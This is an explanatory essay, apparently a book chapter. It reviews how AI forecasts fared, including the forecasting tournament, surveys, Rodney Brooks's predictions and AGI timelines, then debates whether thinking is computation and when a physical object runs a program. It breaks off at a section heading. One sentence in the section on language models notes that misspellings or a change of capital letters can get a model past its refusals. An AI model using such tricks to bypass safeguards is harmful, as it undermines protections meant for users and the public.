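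The collection's median date is 2030, and as of 2026 some forecasters still give that year. It is therefore too early to treat the collection as proof that people who put dates on AI are always wrong, though it is often cited that way.

### A tournament with fixed questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). They made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the outcomes of 38 are now known.

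One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to this result and to the scores that language models later achieved in three standard tests.

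| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups greatly underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. One such miss would prove little, because about one in 43 events given a 2.3 per cent chance should happen. All four misses depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The participants also gave their answers before ChatGPT came out that November.

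Both the experts and the superforecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The superforecasters predicted less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate than the experts on the first and less accurate on the second. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

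Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The median forecast was much better than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. This comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on both kinds of question, so the comparison doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad gold.

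### Forecasts for a year or less

Forecasting is easier when the deadline is near and the trend is already steep. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the organisers.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
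| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Only the score on SWE-Bench Verified was lower than forecast. Some respondents had argued that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start to improve, and that companies would train their models specifically for this test. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 80 per cent. The forecasts for Cybench were too low. Some forecasters expected companies not to publish high scores, because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

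Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. Anyone who answered after that had already seen over half of the year's rise. The respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, since AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

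Even so, they badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion. However, tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would still have produced only $19.2 billion, and tripling was at the top of the range of growth rates that many of them used. They also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 per cent did.

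A more representative group also underestimated how well AI would do on tests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

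The same panel had given a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. This happened about a year later. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, has not decided whether to pay, because it wrote the rules without such help in mind. The forecast was right, since the experts thought the event more likely than not and set only a latest date. The quarter of experts who gave it 30 per cent or less were further off.

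### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is among the best-known sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some things would happen "by" a certain year, but that most would happen "no earlier than" a certain year or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

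Brooks has done best with his predictions about robots. He wrote that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry parcels from a van into a house. In August 2026 he marked both predictions correct in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, about 18 months early, because nobody had convincingly demonstrated either ability even in a laboratory. He is very probably right, but both predictions remain open until 2028, and Dreyfus looked right for about thirty years before the counterexamples appeared.

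Brooks's predictions are easier to get right than they look because of their form. Of the 18 entries about cars, 17 give only an earliest date or say "not in my lifetime". His prediction that nobody could buy a flying car before 2036 will be correct even if flying cars never go on sale. Such a prediction is informative only if other people expected the event sooner. In 2018 many did, and Brooks recalls that readers thought him very pessimistic.

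Predicting that something will happen by a given date is riskier, and his results here are more mixed. He expected some large city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now says this prediction is in "grave danger". He also expected companies to offer a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025, and marked himself wrong. A lenient marker might have accepted this prediction, since popular chatbots could draw on earlier conversations by then.

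Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis is harder to score. He said they would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He originally meant cars that need no human help at all, but in the August revision he agreed to count services like that of Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, in which remote staff can advise a car that is stuck. The prediction is safe under either definition. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would need to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

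But in another entry, Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. Waymo has offered this to the public in San Francisco since 2024, so he was about eight years too pessimistic, unless its cars don't count as driverless. There is a case for saying they don't, because they sometimes rely on staff. During a power cut in the city in December 2025, the cars repeatedly sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Still, most people would call a car driverless if nobody was at the wheel, and a marker who accepts that for the 50 cities has to accept it here too.

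Brooks's predictions about deep learning are the weakest on his list. He expected the popular press to start running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. A few such articles would make that true whatever happened to the technology, and in December 2026 every leading AI system is still a deep neural network. He also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts this as fulfilled by large language models. But language models are deep learning, and he himself describes them as networks with many more layers. He was right that something big would come and that its key paper already existed. As worded, though, the prediction has not come true, and it has about a year left.

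Like Kurzweil, Brooks marks his own predictions. He has added a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble something he said would take much longer but differ from what people had originally promised. The distinction is sometimes fair, as with the remote staff, but it can only excuse predictions that were too pessimistic. Unlike most forecasters, he keeps the original wording in view and publishes his misses. Outside volunteers could mark his list, as others marked Kurzweil's. They would have trouble with one of his newer predictions, that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, because "pathetic" is a matter of judgement.

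### The dates people give now

Forecasters in 2026 still disagree by decades about human-level AI, partly because they define it differently.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
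| AI researchers, 2023, asked about tasks | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023, asked about occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | One system meets four conditions, including assembling a model car | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, January 2026 | Roughly, AI matches top experts at nearly all mental work | 2030 |

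The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the LEAP date is a prediction of when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it appears. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert put the chance that it happens before 2039 at 25 per cent, before 2050 at 50 per cent and before 2065 at 75 per cent. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not, the chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent in about 2057. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a median of 2047.

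The two dates from AI researchers come from one survey of almost 2,800 people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the date for occupations was 69 years later. A change of wording moved the date that far, so the researchers can't have had one settled date in mind. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people report the date for tasks much more often. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists that date as 2061 in the survey published in 2018, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

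The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. Its median date for AGI moved from 2027 to 2030, according to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting*. The Metaculus figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which adds that Metaculus forecasters once put AGI about 50 years away. Shane Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, earlier than any date in the table.

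Definitions explain only part of the spread in dates. The researchers' question about tasks sets the hardest standard because it includes physical work, but their date is slightly earlier than LEAP's date for office work alone. They also gave it in 2023, before much of the recent progress. The LEAP experts and the AI Futures Project are forecasting fairly similar things, but their dates are two decades apart, so they must disagree about how AI will develop.

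### What the errors license

The founders expected too much, while the tournament's participants expected too little, and both groups included well-informed people. A common argument is that people should add decades to whatever experts say now, because experts have promised thinking machines within twenty years since 1960. That would make sense if forecasters always erred in the same direction, but a fixed correction based on 1960 would have made the forecasts of 2022 worse.

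Forecasters have kept underestimating AI, but that doesn't mean human-level machines must be closer than they think. The recent underestimates were mostly about test scores, and a model can do well on a test without being able to do a job. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 predicted the year's results no better than those who expected it later. Someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still think they are weak evidence of when AI will replace an accountant. In the tournament, too, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views about the risks of the coming century.

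Revisions are better evidence than old failures, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should do so now. The researchers' date for tasks moved 12 years earlier between two surveys published a year apart, and the Metaculus date has also moved much earlier, which suggests that both groups were slow to take in what had happened. LEAP's experts may be slow too. In April and May 2026, their median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the record when the survey opened. But the AI Futures Project had to move its date later, so even recent forecasts have not all erred in the same direction.

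How much to trust a track record depends on what is being forecast. The median forecast of a crowd has been a decent guide to measured quantities a year ahead, with errors of up to about 20 percentage points on tests and a factor of two on revenue. Brooks's caution has been a better guide to robots in ordinary homes than the promises of the companies that make them. The only people with a track record on human-level AI are those whose predicted dates have already passed.

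The tournament's next questions close in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. Otherwise it will barely separate the two groups, because both thought an affirmation unlikely.

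## The claim that thinking is computation

The founders disagreed about dates, but most of them took it for granted that a machine could think, because they regarded thinking as a kind of computation. If they were right, building a mind is a matter of finding the program. People on both sides of the argument often run together three claims:

- A computer can simulate the brain closely enough for some purpose.
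- The brain itself computes, and its computations explain how people reason, see and remember (the computational theory of mind).
- Computing is all there is to having a mind, so anything that ran the right computation would have one (computational functionalism).

A good simulation of the brain would not prove that the brain computes, just as a computer simulation of a storm does not prove that the storm computes. Even if the brain does compute, that would not mean that computing is enough for a mind, since a pocket calculator computes but has no mind.

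### What a Turing machine does

In 1936 Turing wanted to prove that no step-by-step method could settle every question in a certain system of logic. For that he needed an exact definition of calculation, and he based it on a person working with pencil and paper.

A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list. A head scans one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table gives the next action for every combination of state and symbol. A machine following the table below adds one to a binary number, starting at the number's rightmost digit in a state called "carry".

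| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | 0 | Move left and stay in "carry" |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Carry | Blank | 1 | Stop |

Given 1011, which is binary for eleven, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s, then changes the 0 to their left to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The table specifies only marks and moves, with no reference to numbers.

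Turing also described a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its own tape and does whatever that machine would do. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory.

The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent definition. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person can calculate by following exact instructions without insight. Turing did not think anyone could prove this mathematically. The main evidence is that several very different definitions of calculation cover exactly the same functions, and that nobody has found a counterexample.

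### Why the thesis doesn't make the brain a computer

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that the thesis concerns what such a person could work out, given enough paper. Newell later described it as a thesis about the most general kind of machine, which is a much bolder claim. One can imagine a machine that does each step in half the time of the one before. It would complete infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first, and could determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in every case. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule out such a machine, though the laws of physics may well do so.

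The Church–Turing thesis also leaves open whether the brain computes at all. Piccinini (2007) points out in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that some mechanisms compute and others, such as stomachs, don't. If the brain follows step-by-step instructions, the thesis limits what it can work out that way. A version of the thesis stretched to cover every physical process would apply to digestion too, so it would explain nothing about thinking in particular.

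The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a better argument. A theory of intelligence explains nothing if it relies on a part that is already intelligent, so psychologists must keep dividing the mind until "any fool" could do each part's job. Turing machines do jobs of that kind. Piccinini accepts that the parts must lack intelligence but not that they must compute, because a part can lack intelligence without following instructions, as a heart valve does. Whether the brain computes is therefore an empirical question for neuroscience and psychology.

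Simulation of a chaotic system is limited because tiny errors grow until the program diverges from the real system. This matters less for AI than for weather forecasting, since a simulated brain would only have to behave like some person, without predicting what a particular person will do next.

### The hypothesis of 1976

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, which they presented in a 1975 lecture and published in 1976, is a specific version of the claim that the brain computes. For them, a pattern is a symbol because of what the system can do with it. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. In a chess program, the stored board designates the real board because it lets the program choose moves that depend on the real position. An expression can also designate a process, and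 the system interprets the expression by carrying out the process. General-purpose computers fit this definition, as Newell and Simon intended.

Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They took general intelligence to have the same range as human action. A system that has it can act in any real situation in a way that suits its ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

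By 1975 scores of programs could handle puzzles, scheduling, language or visual scenes. Many of the General Problem Solver's basic mechanisms came from recordings of people thinking aloud. Newell and Simon also argued that their hypothesis had no serious rival, because neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had specified a mechanism that could produce intelligent behaviour in a complex task.

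All of this evidence was weaker than it looked. The programs did narrow tasks, whereas the hypothesis was about general intelligence. Newell and Simon wrote that no limits had yet become apparent and blamed slow progress on modest resources, although Lighthill had described the limits at length three years earlier. People thinking aloud can report only the thoughts they can put into words, which leaves out how they recognise a face. The lack of a rival hypothesis was a fair point in 1976, but it could count as support only until somebody proposed one.

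### Pain in an octopus and the language of thought

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for a broader view in the 1960s. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) argues against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory would have to find one such state that occurs in every creature in pain, including mammals, octopuses and any aliens, and in no creature that can't feel pain. The same would have to hold for hunger and every other mental state. Putnam thought it far more likely that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and its effects on behaviour and other states.

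Block's *What is functionalism?* illustrates the idea with a two-state machine. Each time it receives a "1", it switches state and outputs "Odd" or "Even", alternating between them. Being in the first state consists entirely in responding to a "1" with "Odd" and moving to the other state. An engineer could build this machine from gears or transistors.

The best argument for functionalism is that people already decide whether an octopus is hungry by watching what it does. Similar behaviour in two animals is some reason to think their minds are similarly organised, but a much weaker reason to think their chemistry is the same. Critics reply that hunger in an octopus and hunger in a person may be two different states that resemble each other. Functionalism also has to explain how pain feels, which is the hardest part of defending the claim that computation is enough for a mind.

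Putnam's original version treated each mental state as a single state of a machine with finitely many states, but there seems to be no limit to the number of thoughts a person could have. It also didn't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, answered in 1975 that thoughts have parts. He proposed a language of thought, in which mental symbols for JOHN, LOVES and MARY combine like words in a sentence. Rearranging the same symbols gives the other thought. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, a thinker could form 100 million such simple thoughts. The proposal also explains how a mechanism can reason well. A rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" depends only on the shapes of the symbols, as the carry table does, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood.

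Fodor's theory is about how the brain computes. One can accept it without agreeing that computing is all there is to the mind, and Fodor himself doubted that it covered everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, he held that how Turing-style rules process a symbol depends only on the symbol's own parts and their arrangement. But choosing the best explanation of some evidence depends on what is relevant and simple given everything else one believes, and he thought nobody knew how to model that.

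### Marr's three levels, applied to seeing depth

David Marr, a British vision scientist, separated three questions about any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why its answer is the right one. The algorithmic level concerns what representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns what physical parts carry out those steps. The use of two eyes to see depth shows how the questions differ.

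Each eye sees the world from a slightly different position, so near objects shift more between the two images than far ones. For two points roughly straight ahead, the difference in shift, called the disparity, is approximately

disparity = distance between the eyes × (1 ÷ nearer distance − 1 ÷ farther distance)

in radians. With eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, a cup half a metre away and a wall one metre away differ by 3.7 degrees. Two objects at 10 and 10.5 metres, also half a metre apart, differ by about 0.018 degrees, which is some 210 times less. This explains why a second eye helps so much in threading a needle and so little in judging the distance of a hill. It would be equally true of a robot with two cameras.

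The system can use the formula only after it has matched points in one image to points in the other. In a picture made of random dots, every dot has many possible matches. Marr and Tomaso Poggio solved this problem in 1976 by relying on the facts that a point on a surface is in only one place and that most surfaces are smooth. In their program, neighbouring matches at the same depth strengthened each other, and competing matches for the same dot weakened each other, until one set remained. The program found the hidden shapes in random-dot pictures, as people do. But other algorithms can find them too, so its success did not prove that the brain uses this one. Three years later, Marr and Poggio proposed a different algorithm for human vision.

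Physiologists have found cells in the visual cortex that respond to particular disparities, so the brain registers the quantity the theory uses. That is good evidence that this part of the brain computes. The geometry doesn't predict how those cells get their connections, or why a child whose eyes point in different directions in early life may never see depth this way, so biologists still have to explain both.

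### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematics proves that minds are not machines. His argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

1. Suppose that a program, F, proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, which amounts to "F does not prove G".
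3. If F proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is false. F would then contradict itself. If F is consistent, therefore, it does not prove G.
4. That is exactly what G states, so G is true, and the mathematician can see that it is.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F can't, which contradicts the supposition. No such program exists.

The mistake is in step 4. The mathematician has shown only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To remove the "if", the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, but F is an enormously complicated program that captures everything the mathematician can prove. Putnam made this objection when Lucas first told him the argument. Gödel also showed that a consistent program of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and Lucas gives no good reason to think that people can prove theirs.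 Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, was confident in his axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

The physicist Roger Penrose later tried to close the gap. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version, in which the mathematician starts out knowing that his own reasoning is sound and infers that F must be sound if he is F. But this assumes the kind of self-knowledge that was in doubt. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human can ever solve. As Koellner notes, he did not argue that his theorems rule out a mechanical mind.

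Philosophers and logicians broadly agree that Lucas's argument fails. But the theorems that computers proved in 2026 do not refute it, because Lucas needed only one truth that a machine could not prove.

### Robots without maps and a governor without a program

Other critics thought the computational theory misunderstood what minds are for. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots with no map or central planner. One layer of control turned the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards places it could see in the distance. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look at its surroundings again instead of storing a description of them. These robots coped with cluttered offices far better than Shakey, which planned its route through a stored model of its rooms.

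Brooks had a strong case against central planning, but not against computation, since each layer was itself a small program. A robot vacuum cleaner without a map also can't remember where it has been, so it cleans some places twice and misses others. The company Brooks co-founded added mapping to its Roombas in 2015 for this reason.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a deeper objection in 1995, using the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine and lets the arms drop again. A programmer given the same job might write a loop that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The governor has no such steps. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other,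 and differential equations describe both at once. Van Gelder suggested that the mind might be more like the governor than like the loop.

Van Gelder's example refutes the argument that the brain must compute because it controls behaviour. It is less convincing as a model of thought. The engine's speed always acts on the arms, whereas people can think about next summer or a dead relative, and something in the brain has to stand in for what is absent. Continuous change doesn't rule out computation either. The voltages in a laptop also change continuously, but the program is still the best explanation of what the laptop does. Descriptions like van Gelder's have worked best for activities such as walking and reaching, where body and surroundings continuously affect each other.

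### What language models show about symbols

Newell and Simon had said that their account of thinking had no rival, but neural networks became one. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that a network could learn to understand "dogs chase cats" without being able to understand "cats chase dogs", which would be very odd in a person. They argued that a network designed to guarantee both would just be a symbol system built out of artificial neurons.

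Language models have weakened that argument. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Models still make mistakes that a rule-following system would not. For example, a misspelling or a change of capital letters can make a model answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. But people are not perfectly logical either, and both people and models judge an argument's validity partly by how believable its conclusion is.

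Any general intelligence that language models achieve supports the claim that symbol systems are *sufficient* for it, because the models run on digital computers, which fit the 1976 definition of a symbol system. However, Newell and Simon expected to achieve general intelligence by heuristic search through structures that people could read, and the success of a trained network lends little support to that expectation.

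It is harder to say whether symbols are *necessary*. Practically every artificial network runs on a digital computer, so judging by the hardware would make them all count as symbol systems. The test has to be applied to the network itself, which represents words as long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer, unlike the stable expressions of 1976. Yet Griffiths and colleagues describe parts of networks that behave rather like symbol processors. Some copy an earlier item in the text almost regardless of what it is, much as a program copies the value of a variable. Researchers have also found a pattern of activity that is close to an expression that designates a process. They recorded it while a model was working through examples of opposites, and when they inserted it in another context, the model began to give opposites there.

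These mechanisms can be fragile. Researchers traced how a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found that the mechanism breaks down after small changes to the sentence's grammar. A well-written symbolic rule for the same task would not fail so easily.

The text a model produces is a better candidate for a symbol system than anything inside the network. When a model works through a problem in writing, its sentences stay in place, can refer to almost anything and affect what it does next. It can also write a program and have a computer run it. A network combined with the text it produces therefore meets most of the 1976 definition of a symbol system, though the network still determines what that text contains.

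Researchers disagree about what to conclude. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, thinks that neural networks have weakened the hypothesis but that nobody has found a satisfactory replacement. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) argues that symbols are mainly tools for communicating with others and oneself, and that they describe thinking but don't constitute it. Griffiths and colleagues place symbols at Marr's computational level. They think logic and grammar describe the problems people solve, while networks may better describe how people solve them. They add that networks learn to solve such problems only when they train on material that symbol systems produced, such as language and computer code.

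Large language models count against the hypothesis as Newell and Simon understood it, because much of what they attributed to symbol structures, including fluent grammar and much of common sense, does not need structures that anyone designed. The models don't show that general intelligence is possible without symbols, since the strongest ones write out long chains of symbols when a problem is hard. They are also an uncertain guide to the brain. A child learns to speak from between 10 million and 100 million words, while a large language model trains on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many, so the two can hardly be learning in the same way.

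## When a physical object counts as running a program

To say that a brain or a computer chip runs a program is to say that its physical states correspond to the program's states. Nobody can find a 0 or a 1 just by looking inside either one. If the standard for a correspondence is too loose, every object runs every program. A kidney would then be as much a computer as a brain is, and calling the brain a computer could not explain how anyone thinks.

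### Putnam's rock

Putnam proposed in the 1960s that an object performs a computation if one can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that, whenever the object is in a state paired with one step, it goes into a state paired with the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the simple mapping account. Such a pairing is very easy to find because the definition puts no limit on which physical states one may group together.

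In 1988 Putnam used this freedom to attack the functionalism he had once defended. Chalmers (1996) quotes the argument at length in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. It involves a machine that switches between two states, A and B, at every step, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps altering the rock slightly, so its exact physical condition never repeats. We can call the conditions it passes through in the first minute r1, those in the second r2, and so on.

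| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's condition | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 | r7 |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can define "A" as being in r1, r3, r5 or r7, and "B" as being in r2, r4 or r6. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the machine does. The trick works for any machine that takes no input. We can make the rock run seven steps of a chess program playing itself by assigning the program's seven states, in order, to r1 through r7.

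The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that nobody can assign these labels without first running the chess program elsewhere, so nobody could ever learn a move from the rock. That is true, but a computer presumably still computes when nobody consults it, so a full answer has to identify something about the rock itself that keeps it from counting as running the program.

### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

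Searle argued from what kind of thing a computer is, without giving a construction like Putnam's. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody thinks of making one out of pigeons. But cognitive scientists say that trained pigeons could form a computer, because a computer only needs something that can count as 0s and 1s. Searle concluded that being a 1 is not a physical feature like mass, and that a voltage or a peck is a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but that an observer would still have to treat physical states as 0s and 1s.

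### What would have happened

Chalmers answered that running a program takes more than going through the right states once. A calculator that shows 9 after 3 × 3 must also be built so that it would have shown 12 after 3 × 4. The rock fails this test in two ways. If somebody had kicked it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a condition with no label. And if the program has a state C that didn't occur in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to C.

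Chalmers then showed that a rock meets his own condition if it has a clock, which ticks whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. (A mark on the rock will do as a dial.) With the dial at 1, the ticks stand for the states of the actual run. With the dial at 2, the first tick stands for C, and the later ticks stand for the states that follow C in the program. Further dial settings cover the remaining states in the same way. All the what-ifs are then true, so a rock with a clock and a dial runs every program that takes no input.

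He blamed the problem on using programs without input, which can only follow a fixed path, whereas a person would have acted differently if the phone had rung. But allowing input doesn't solve the problem. An object that records all its inputs is in a different state after every possible history, so we can label each history with the state the program would have reached. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it counts as testing for primes under this definition.

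### Separate parts

Chalmers's solution was to treat the program's state as a list of values, like the symbols on a Turing machine's tape, and to require each value to correspond to a separate region of the object. Every combination of values must also lead to the right next combination. A program with only 300 values, each with two possible settings, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so labelling one sequence of conditions in a rock does not meet this requirement.

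Under Chalmers's definition, an object could falsely count as running a program only if each part recorded what every other part had been doing. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, which is more than any rock or wall could hold. Chalmers admitted that an impossibly large object would still meet his definition, and he thought it needed another clause to exclude such an object.

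The requirement for separate regions may also exclude too much. Many computers move a stored value around in memory as space becomes free, so the value has no region of its own. Chalmers suggested loosening the condition for such cases but left open how far it could be loosened before the rock would again count as running the program.

The what-if condition has a stranger consequence. Two machines could go through the same physical changes all day, but if somebody had cut the spare circuits that one of them needed for other inputs, only the intact machine would be running the program. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) observes that the machines in such cases don't differ in what they are actually doing. This consequence is harmless for ordinary computing, where people want a working smoke alarm even though a broken one is just as silent in a clean room. But it is awkward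 for a functionalist, who would have to say that someone's pain today depends on circuits that did nothing today. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that for a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as the program. The weaker version is enough for Putnam's argument if a mind depends only on what actually happens.

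### Every program or some program

Unlimited pancomputationalism is the claim that everything runs every program, and limited pancomputationalism is the weaker claim that everything runs at least one. Chalmers rejects the unlimited claim. He accepts the limited one because any object, even a rock, implements a machine with a single state that never changes.

Causal accounts of computation exclude many matches between physical states and program states, because they require each physical state to cause the next. Suppose a rock warming in the morning sun passes through four temperatures, which we label 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock isn't running a program that alternates between 0 and 1, because the sun causes each rise, not the previous temperature. A swinging pendulum is running that program if we label the two ends of its swing 0 and 1, because being at one end causes it to move to the other.

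If the limited claim is true, "the brain computes" is true but almost uninformative, and a useful claim would have to specify which program the brain runs. That seems tolerable, just as chemists accept that everything consists of atoms. A better objection is that any complicated object fits a great many computational descriptions. A model of a galaxy can divide space into large cells or small ones, and the galaxy would apparently be running all of these models at once.

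### Adding meaning or purpose

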